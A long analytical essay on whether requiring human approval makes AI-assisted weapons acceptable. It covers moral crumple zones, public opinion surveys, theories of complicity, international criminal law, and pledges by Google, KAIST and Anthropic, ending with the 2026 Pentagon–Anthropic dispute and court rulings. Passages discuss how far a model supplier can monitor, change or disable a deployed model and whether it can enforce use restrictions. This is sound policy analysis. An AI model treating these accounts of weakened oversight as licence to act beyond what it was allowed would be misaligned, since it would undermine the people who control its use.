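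### The moral crumple zone

Keeping an officer in the process can be unfair to the officer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complicated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

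One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water there was, and a related reading misled the operators. Managers had also ignored a pipe that had kept clogging for weeks.

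Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft that largely flew themselves. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but the designers had made that mistake much easier to make.

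Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the problem is. Her subject is also public blame more than legal liability. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the software. The machine's operators could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had identified the fault before the story became widely known.

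The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado don't fit the pattern neatly either. They had as little real control as the operators Elish describes, but US Central Command didn't scapegoat them.

Sparrow fears a gap in which nobody can fairly be blamed, while Elish's crumple zone describes people who are blamed unfairly. Requiring an officer's approval can replace the first problem with the second. It identifies someone to blame, but if the officer couldn't have known better, punishing that officer is no fairer than punishing Sparrow's commander.

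### Can a token approval be worse than none?

Suppose an officer approves 1,000 targets a day and almost never refuses one. The approvals may do little harm in themselves, but they can draw attention away from more important decisions, such as how long each review should take, how certain the software's target identifications must be and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. If a weapon openly chooses its own targets, investigators are likely to ask who sent it and how well it had performed in tests, but if an officer clicked "approve", they may look only at the officer.

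The philosopher Michael Robillard ends the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) by saying that there are "no killer robots, just us". This usefully corrects talk of machines deciding to kill, but "us" includes many people, and a token human approval makes it easier to hold the wrong person responsible.

Adding a human decision can also weaken other safeguards, since semi-autonomous weapons normally skip the Pentagon's senior review. For example, a weapon's software might make 100 errors in 1,000 attacks, and a hurried officer might catch 10 of them. A fully autonomous version would need senior review, and the extra testing might remove 40 of the errors before use. The semi-autonomous version would then hit 90 wrong targets, and the autonomous version 60.

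These numbers are invented, and the comparison can easily go the other way. If the testing is the same in both cases, the hurried officer prevents 10 wrongful attacks. People can also refuse a plainly monstrous order, even if they approve a thousand ordinary ones without scrutiny. So a token approval is worse than none only if it replaces something better, such as testing or an honest account of who set the rules. That is a reason to stop counting it as a safeguard, but not necessarily to remove the officer.

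### What the public thinks

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each between 28 January and 2 March 2026. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so the midpoint is 4. The averages of the nine national scores are:

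| | Decision support | "Human in the loop" | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | 5.3 (finding supply routes) | 5.2 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.1 (drones that jam communications) |
| Lethal | 5.1 (identifying targets for air strikes) | 4.9 (suggesting attacks during combat) | 4.5 (destroying enemy units without human intervention) |

The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country. Support for it was about 0.4 points lower than for software that suggests attacks, whereas full autonomy hardly changed support for the non-lethal uses. Even so, average support for the autonomous lethal system was below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89, and it reached 5.06 in Taiwan.

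General opinions about AI predicted these answers better than moral objections did. Across the six uses, people who were one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society gave ratings 0.63 points higher. The same difference in principled opposition to lethal autonomy lowered ratings by 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. For the autonomous lethal system alone, principled opposition lowered support by 0.17 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.21), but belief in AI's benefits raised it by 0.74.

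The survey measures views on human approval less well than its labels imply. The lethal "human in the loop" question describes AI that suggests attacks but doesn't mention that anyone has to approve them. The question about the autonomous system calls it a "defence system", which may have reminded people of guns that shoot down missiles. Many people also gave no opinion. In France, 28.5% chose "cannot assess" or gave no answer for all or nearly all of the six uses, compared with under a tenth in China.

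The answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, Americans rated the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control at 6.05 out of 7, but they rated a system that makes such decisions without human control at 4.31. They may sincerely hold the principle but make an exception for defence, or they may not have thought about it much. Either way, an average of their answers can't show whether the principle is right.

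A consistent majority wouldn't settle the moral question either, because whether a killing wrongs the victim doesn't depend on how many people elsewhere find it appropriate. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where the question is less abstract. Public opinion matters more for what governments can do without a backlash, and it gives them a reason to advertise a human decision, whether or not that decision is meaningful.

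### What each argument asks of the officer

In the table, a rushed approval means that an officer has a few seconds to decide, sees only the software's label and is under pressure to say yes.

| Argument | What the approving person must do | Does a rushed approval meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap (Sparrow) | Understand the system's weaknesses and have a real chance to refuse, so that blame is fair | Usually not; more of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace |
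| Dignity (Asaro, Heyns) | Consider whether to take this particular life | No |
| Soldiers' bargain (Skerker and colleagues) | Choose the target personally | Only on paper, if the software made the choice |
| Right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | Have a good reason to think this attack is justified | Only if the officer knows the software is reliable in these conditions |
| Results (Arkin) | Prevent more harm than the review causes by blocking or delaying justified attacks | Sometimes; it depends on measured error rates |
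| Moral crumple zone (Elish) | Have as much control as blame | No |

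## Can knowingly supporting human-approved weapons be justified?

An officer who has studied the video, knows the software's weaknesses and has a good reason to attack may be justified in approving a particular strike. That doesn't settle whether an engineer was justified in writing the tracking software, because the engineer's work contributes to every attack the weapon makes, and the engineer usually knows almost nothing about any of them.

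A researcher who knows that an army will use the work might defend it like this:

1. Some weapons that need human approval serve a just defence.
2. This research makes those weapons better at it.
3. The person who approves each strike bears the decision to kill.
4. So the research is permissible.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Some weapons serve a just defence, but the researcher is helping one particular army, or perhaps anyone who can download the code, and their cause may not be just. The conclusion also depends on the approval step lasting as long as the software does. A researcher can sometimes give good reasons to believe that the work will serve a just defence and that the approval step will last, and then the argument deserves a serious answer.

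### Defence and precision

The claim about just defence is the easiest to accept. Most people who aren't pacifists think a country may use force against an invader. Ukraine, for example, uses drones that fly themselves the last few hundred metres to a vehicle a soldier has chosen. If the soldier may launch such a drone, it would be strange if nobody were allowed to make one.

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Galliott and Forge (2021) disagree about whether engineers should do such work. Jai Galliott, who studies military technology at the University of New South Wales, argues that they may even have a duty to do it. He reasons that people with more power to prevent harm have a stronger obligation to use it, and that a designer who withdraws leaves the task to less scrupulous firms. He also argues that states often stay out of humanitarian crises for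 fear of losing their own troops, and that autonomous technology might make them more willing to intervene.

Galliott also makes the case for precision. He suggests that a weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike that someone had ordered, or store the locations of schools and hospitals in its memory. The software would then guard against the officer's mistakes, although the human is usually seen as the safeguard. However, someone has to keep a stored list up to date, and it would have saved the school in Minab only if somebody had added the school to it.

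Precision doesn't make a war just, since a more accurate drone helps an aggressor as much as a defender. Researchers who publish their methods can't choose which side uses them. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who works for a country with a just cause and can keep the work from spreading.

Galliott defends work on fully autonomous weapons, so his argument doesn't depend on an officer approving the weapon's use. His opponent, the philosopher John Forge, rejects all weapons research, including research on weapons that require such approval. The approval step matters most to people between these positions, who would help build a weapon only if it required that approval.

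### Does the officer's choice absolve the engineer?

Someone who sells a kitchen knife is not usually to blame if the customer stabs a neighbour, because the customer made a free choice that the seller had no reason to expect. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between the first person's conduct and the harm. The engineer hopes that the officer's approval also counts as one.

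In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to it through a principal. If I pay a hitman, only the hitman is the killer, but I caused the killing and have to answer for that. Likewise, an engineer whose software contributed to a wrongful strike could truthfully say that the officer who approved it did the killing, but the engineer would still have to justify contributing to it.

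The approval also doesn't break the causal chain on this account, because an intervening act breaks it only if the act is abnormal. It would be abnormal for an officer to steal the software to murder a personal enemy, but not to approve a strike, because the engineer built the system for that use.

Engineers are less responsible for the result when the officer really decides whether to approve it. A rushed approval leaves most of the decision to the software, and so to the people who designed it. Engineers who rely on the officer's judgement therefore have reason to find out how long reviews take and how often officers refuse. It would be inconsistent to advertise software that makes approval almost effortless and then say that the officer alone is responsible for the decision.

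### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge thinks that designing weapons is always wrong. His argument doesn't depend on pacifism, according to a summary of his 2019 book. He starts from the principle that harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. He applies the same condition to providing the means to harm, as weapons designers do.

He distinguishes three purposes an object can have. Its primary purpose is what the designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. Scaring off an attacker with the rifle is a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the rifle can kill. Putting a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barracks is a secondary purpose, unrelated to the design. Designers are always responsible for the primary purpose.

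Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would also condemn people who design cars. Forge's answer is that only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. A terrorist may drive a truck into a crowd, but the designer made the truck to carry goods.

Forge's main argument is that designs outlive the causes they were meant to serve. Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany, but Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. Paul Mauser's carbine dates from 1898, and German death squads used it more than forty years later to murder civilians in the Soviet Union. Building a tank supplies one tank, usually for a war already under way, while a design allows anyone who has it to build thousands, in places and decades the designer can't foresee. Forge concludes that no designer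 can have good reason to believe that a weapon will have only justified uses.

Forge argues in *The Morality of weapons research* that no weapon is inherently defensive. On this view, a designer cannot avoid the moral problem by working only on defensive weapons. Forge (2014), in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, argues that the standard appeal to defence and deterrence does not justify weapons research. In *The Real Costs of War*, he applies this argument even to research for a just war. The future harms of a new weapon are impossible to calculate, but he thinks they must still be taken into account.

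Forge's historical examples count against treating human approval as a justification, because every one of these weapons had a human in the loop. The men with Mauser carbines chose each of their victims. An approval step can prevent mistakes, but it doesn't protect anyone when the person approving intends to do wrong.

Still, Forge's conclusion is stronger than his principle supports. The principle requires a weapon to prevent at least as much harm as it causes, while the conclusion requires it to have only justified uses. The T-34 tank may well have prevented far more harm in the war against Germany than it later caused in Berlin and Budapest. Forge can reply that its designers couldn't have known this, but engineers who refuse to help arm a country facing invasion also can't know how much harm their refusal will allow.

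Forge gives that cost less weight because he holds that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. This is his main disagreement with Galliott, who finds the position too demanding of designers and too indifferent to the people they might protect. Forge's position also implies, oddly, that the workers who built the tanks in wartime acted rightly while the people who designed them acted wrongly, even though the workers could not have built the tanks without the design.

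### The same software without the officer

Forge's point about designs applies especially to software for perception and tracking. A program that finds and follows trucks can send its output to an officer's screen or directly to the weapon, so removing the approval step may not require any change to the program's code.

Better perception may even make the removal of human approval more likely, because a check that rarely finds a mistake starts to look like a delay. If an engineer defends the work because it improves precision and because a human approves each strike, improving precision can therefore weaken the justification based on human approval.

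Some other work is useful mainly when a person is deciding, such as a display that puts independent evidence beside the software's label, a program that hides the label until the operator has recorded an opinion, or a log of the targets officers refused. A researcher who wants to help only human-approved weapons can claim to be doing so much more credibly with this work than with a tracker.

Software is cheaper to copy than a rifle, but a developer that keeps the program on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Mauser could not do that, and the difference may help the researcher's case. The developer loses this control once the software is on the customer's machines, as it must be in a drone that has to work without a radio link.

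### Complicity in someone else's strike

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, so an engineer who helped with a justified strike is not complicit in it. Philosophers disagree about what would make an engineer complicit in a strike that was wrong.

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that intentionally taking part in a group's act is enough to make someone accountable for it. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them, so each could say that he had made no difference. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) still holds every airman accountable for the firestorm, because each intentionally joined in the bombing. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm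 that someone at home in Iowa does not.

On this view, an engineer on a drone's targeting team can't escape responsibility by pointing out that colleagues wrote 99% of the code. A mathematician whose theorem the tracker uses may have contributed more to its success, but never intended to take part in anything military. It is harder to say whether the engineer takes part in a wrongful strike that somebody orders five years later, after removing the approval step, because the engineer joined a project to build a weapon that required human approval.

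Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin look at the contribution instead. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution that does, or at least could, help cause another person's wrong. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them is a principal. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, they express the blame a helper deserves as a formula:

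blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing to the wrongdoer's act and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is the seriousness of that act. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong and whether the helper could still undo it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

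Help is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any realistic version of events. It is only potentially essential if the wrong needed it in some realistic versions but not others. A backup assassin who never fires is potentially essential, because the first assassin might have missed. Much of the work on a weapon is probably also only potentially essential, because several teams could have written a good enough tracker.

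Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they interact. Suppose an engineer's responsibility is 0.5 because she half suspects that the army is attacking civilians. The badness is 10, her contribution is 0.1 and she doesn't share the army's purpose, so her blame is 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she then reads proof of the attacks and carries on, her responsibility rises to 1 and her blame doubles, although her work hasn't changed. If someone forces her to do the work at gunpoint, her responsibility and her blame are both zero. Disapproving of the attacks keeps the second part of the formula at zero but doesn't change the first part.

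The officer's approval makes the engineer's contribution less direct and therefore somewhat smaller, but it doesn't change what she knows or how bad the strike is. Human approval can therefore reduce a helper's share of the blame, but it can't remove it entirely.

### Knowledge and purpose in criminal law

Courts have had to decide a narrower version of this question, about people who help commit crimes. Most strikes in war are not crimes, and neither is an honest, reasonable mistake about a target. But suppose an engineer learns that officers are deliberately using her software to attack villages. She is horrified but keeps updating the software because she needs the job. She *knows* about the crimes, but they are not her *purpose*.

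Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a researcher who knowingly supports a weapon seems at first not to be liable. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who aid a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Summers, in *Prosecuting Generals for War Crimes*, compares this with an American model code, which defines acting purposely as having a "conscious object". According to Case Matrix Network's commentary on the article, a person who helps while hoping that the crime will fail, for example, is not liable, even if the crime is quite likely to succeed.

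Some of the court's judges have read the article less literally. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* explains the dispute using the example of a knife. Someone who hands a knife to an attacker may want the stabbing to happen, or may only know that it will. In *Bemba and others*, the trial judges held that the purpose requirement applied to the act of helping, not to the crime. Rethinking SLIC objects that this makes the word "purpose" redundant, since nobody ships weapons by accident.

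Trial judges took the broader reading again in July 2025, when they convicted Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of helping a militia in the Central African Republic. Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, reports that he had given the militia money, logistical support and political leadership. It was enough that he knew of its violent anti-Muslim agenda. His lawyers argued that some of the payments were closer to humanitarian aid, but the judges made no exception for help that looked neutral. Heinze thinks the law needs a limit of this kind, such as requiring that the help at least increase the risk of a crime. One judge dissented on the purpose requirement, so whether the engineer would be convicted might depend on which judges heard her case.

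Prosecutors may not need to win that argument, because Article 25(3)(d), reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Common purpose*, also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The engineer who read about the villages and carried on could fit that description. The court can try only individuals, so it could try the executives of a company or university but not the institution itself.

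Appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, once acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Serbian general convicted at trial of knowingly aiding atrocities in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. On Jouet's reading, they treated knowledge as essentially irrelevant without evidence that he specifically intended the crimes. Appeal judges at the same tribunal rejected this stricter approach in a later case. *Aiding and Abetting in International Criminal Law* (Hathaway, Francis et al., 2019) describes the limits of this kind of liability as contested, and they still are.

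Courts also differ on how much the help must have contributed to the crime. Sluiter and Yau discuss two Dutch businessmen convicted of aiding war crimes by supplying weapons to Iraq and Liberia in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*. Dutch law requires only that the help had "a certain effect", while the international tribunals required a substantial one. Neither requires proof that the crime would not have happened without the help, so a supplier can't escape liability just by showing that someone else would have made the delivery.

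Victims may have no way to sue a supplier even if it did wrong. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. The court ruled in June that American judges may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law, and that the federal statute on torture doesn't cover people who aid torturers. It didn't decide whether Cisco had helped in the persecution, so a company in a similar position can claim protection from such a lawsuit, but not the court's approval of its conduct.

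### Basic research, general tools and weapons work

How much a researcher has to justify depends heavily on the kind of work. The table applies the questions about complicity to three invented cases.

| Work | What the researcher knows | How much it contributes to a strike | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research: a published theorem about estimating the path of a moving object | That it could have many uses, some of them military | Perhaps essential, but very distant | None |
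| General-purpose tool: a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs | That armies are likely users, and sometimes which ones | Useful, but someone must adapt it and other programs might do | Usually none |
| Work built for a weapon: training a drone to follow a particular enemy truck | The weapon, the army and often the war | Direct, and sometimes hard to replace quickly | Usually wants the drone to hit its targets |

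The mathematician hardly needs the argument about human approval, because the theorem may also help doctors follow a tumour or ships avoid each other. It would be unreasonable to give up those uses because a missile might use the theorem too. The drone engineer's work has little other use, so the engineer needs the argument most. The engineer can also check it most easily, by asking the army who approves the strikes and what those people see.

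General-purpose tools are the difficult case because work on them can gradually become weapons work. For example, a university group might publish a program for counting traffic, and an air force that downloads it might report that it performs badly on vehicles under camouflage nets. If the group fixes this, it is helping a military use, not just failing to prevent one. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* draws a similar contrast. A researcher who improves facial recognition contributes to later harm but may not be to blame for it, while consultants who customise and install a system that lets an oppressive government track innocent people are committing the wrong themselves.

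Funding is a poor guide to which case applies, because a defence ministry may pay for mathematics that is never used in a weapon, and an unpaid volunteer may adapt a tracker for a drone. Better guides are the purpose of the latest piece of work and whether anyone would want it if there were no weapon.

### How likely must the approval step be to last?

The chance that someone will remove the approval step can be put into a simple calculation. Let B be the net good that the weapon does if the approval step stays, counting the people it protects and subtracting those it wrongly kills. Let H be the net harm that it does if someone removes the step, and q the chance that this happens. The expected value of the work is then

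V(q) = (1 − q)B − qH

Suppose that B is 1 and H is 4, so that removal does four times as much harm as approval does good. If removal is impossible, V is 1. If the chance of removal is 10%, V is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the work still looks worthwhile. At 20%, V is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and above that the expected result is harmful. In general, the break-even chance is B/(B + H), so the worse the weapon would be without approval, the surer a researcher has to be that approval will last.

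A weapon may be in service for decades, so even a small yearly chance of losing its human approval step adds up. If that chance is 3%, the cumulative chance passes 20% during the eighth year. The formula somewhat overstates the problem, because it treats a weapon that loses its approval step in year eight as if it had never had one. A fuller calculation would count the seven years when the step was in place.

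B and H are at least as uncertain as q. If officers approve nearly everything, the approval step prevents few mistakes and B is smaller. Halving B to 0.5 lowers the break-even chance to about 11%. If the army is fighting an unjust war, B may be negative, and then even a permanent approval step can't justify the work. Someone who expects machines to make fewer mistakes than people might object that removing the approval step would do good, making H negative. On that view, the research may well be justified, but not because a human makes the decision.

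### "Someone worse would do it"

Suppose you put the chance of removal at 30%. With the same values for B and H, V is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which favors refusing. But if you refuse, there is an 80% chance that a less careful team will take the job. With that team, the chance of removal is 50%, so the value of its work would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Assuming that nothing happens if nobody steps in, refusing has an expected value of 0.8 × −1.5 = −1.2. Taking part gives −0.5, which is 0.7 better than refusing.

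This is a real argument, and Galliott's worry about less reputable manufacturers is a version of it. It is also sensitive to guesses about people you may never have met:

| Chance that someone replaces you | Chance of removal with the replacement | Expected value if you refuse | Difference you make by taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| 80% | 30% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 10% | +0.4 | −0.9 |
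| 20% | 50% | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Your taking part does slight harm if the person who would replace you is no worse than you, and a lot of harm if they are better. Someone who wants the job is clearly tempted to think badly of the other candidates. Some of those candidates also reason that someone else would do the work if they refused. If five capable engineers each take part because one of the others would, all five may be right about the others, but the project would have had trouble finding staff if they had all refused.

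Even if the numbers are right, people who study complicity don't accept +0.7 as a full answer. Kutz holds that the airmen who bombed Dresden were accountable whether or not each made a difference, and that the same is true of an engineer who joins a wrongful project that would have gone ahead anyway. Philosophers who think complicity requires causation can reach a similar conclusion. Katz, writing about consumers who buy from companies that do wrong, argues that one purchase can contribute to a harm without changing whether it happens. By that reasoning, an engineer whose code is in a missile can contribute to the harm it causes, even if someone else would otherwise have written the code.

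Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that a competitor would otherwise have made the sale. He thinks the dealer still has to justify the sale, and can cite preventing the competitor's sale as a justification only if that was the reason for selling. A dealer who sold for the money can't use this justification. But Gardner also thinks that committing one terrible wrong could be justified if it were the only way to stop a hundred worse ones.

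Lepora and Goodin likewise allow that helping can be the lesser evil. An aid agency may be right to give supplies to a warlord if it must do so to feed the people he controls. They would still say that the agency contributed to a wrong and should admit it, even if it meant well.

Gardner's condition implies that an engineer who joins a weapons project to keep the approval step in place has to keep working to preserve it, and has to reconsider the job if the employer removes it. An engineer who then stays on without objecting probably had some other reason for being there.

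## Do promises to keep a human in the loop hold?

An engineer who supports a weapon only because a person must approve each strike is trusting the employer to keep insisting on the approval step and the customer to keep using it. Since 2018, companies, universities and public funders have made several promises about military work, and some have dropped theirs.

### Google and KAIST in 2018

Google supplied image-recognition software for the Pentagon's Project Maven. When employees objected, the company said the software only flagged images for people to review. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. A manager had assured them the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once the military had the software, it could easily be used to help with both.

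In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and Pichai published AI principles under which the company would not build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. This went further than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because it also ruled out building weapons that need human approval.

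The protest made Google change course, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and it grew into the targeting system that American forces used against Iran in 2026. The employees had been right that a tool for flagging images could become something else.

KAIST, a South Korean university of science and technology, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems in February 2018. Its planned projects included software for recognising and tracking objects. In April the Sydney AI researcher Toby Walsh and more than 50 colleagues from about 30 countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that KAIST would not do such research, and the boycott ended within a week.

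A university depends on the goodwill of other researchers, so the boycott threat was easy to make and hard to ignore. But the centre stayed open, and an object tracker can be used in a weapon with or without a human approval step. The boycotters accepted Shin's word without arranging to check it. The KAIST case is therefore good evidence that researchers can extract a promise, but it provides almost none about whether such a promise holds.

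### How long Google's pledge lasted

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

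The pledge had lasted less than seven years, while many weapons stay in service for decades. A company's pledge differs from a weapon's approval step, and one case can't show how often promises lapse. Still, Google could drop the pledge without anyone's permission, and the 3,000 employees who had won the policy change had no contract to enforce.

Google has since rejected some weapons work. In February 2026, it left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months later, it signed an agreement for classified military work. The Next Web reported that more than 580 employees had written to Pichai urging him to refuse. Google confirmed the deal the next day.

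### What Anthropic refused, and why

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to a notice from its AI office (CDAO, 2025). The journalist Sam Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

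Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

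Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), two days after meeting Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails and oversight did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

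A refusal based on unreliability no longer holds once the weapons become reliable enough. If the Pentagon had accepted the offer, Anthropic would have been working to remove one of its reasons for refusing. That wouldn't have been hypocritical, because people who object to autonomous weapons for making too many mistakes should change their minds if the mistakes become rare enough. But an employee who thinks no machine should ever choose whom to kill can't count on the company to keep refusing. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance is different because it rests on people's liberties, which more accurate surveillance would threaten even more.

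Amodei didn't say how reliable a system would have to be or who would judge the tests, so outsiders can't tell how close the refusal is to ending.

The refusal also covered less than it may seem to. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive but arguably not under this description. The two exceptions also did not cover software that finds targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer approves them. Military staff could therefore use Claude in the Iran campaign without necessarily doing anything the exceptions ruled out.

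### Why the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The department mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and that a company that can forbid a lawful operation has a power nobody voted to give it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

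Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also raised a practical worry in a memo, writing that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour during a war. A commander under missile attack can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone, but Michael said in a later declaration that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon, at a meeting in December 2025, to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

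Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a calmer case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a good argument for choosing another supplier. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was entitled to switch, and Amodei offered several times to help it do so. The argument is weaker as a reason to trust the lawful-use standard with autonomous weapons, because neither American law nor Pentagon policy bans them. A company that agrees to all lawful uses has also agreed to use in those weapons, unless another term excludes it.

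Hegseth threatened to do much more than change suppliers. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government purchasing, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. As Amodei pointed out, Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger in the first case and as essential in the second.

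Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March, yet the following morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

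### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The relevant law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for calling Anthropic an adversary. She set aside the company's designation as a supply-chain risk and, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

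Her ruling also shows that Anthropic had little ability to enforce the restrictions. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't intervene. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from news reports.

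The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so no bad motive is necessary.

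The majority also answered the point that Anthropic couldn't change a model already in service. They said the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The judges rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

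This part of the dispute matters most to other suppliers. If the majority is right, a company that openly limits the use of its product and trains it to follow those limits may be a security risk for that reason alone. A supplier could still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but selling with conditions attached would be much riskier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. At the start of December 2026, only one of the two designations was in force.

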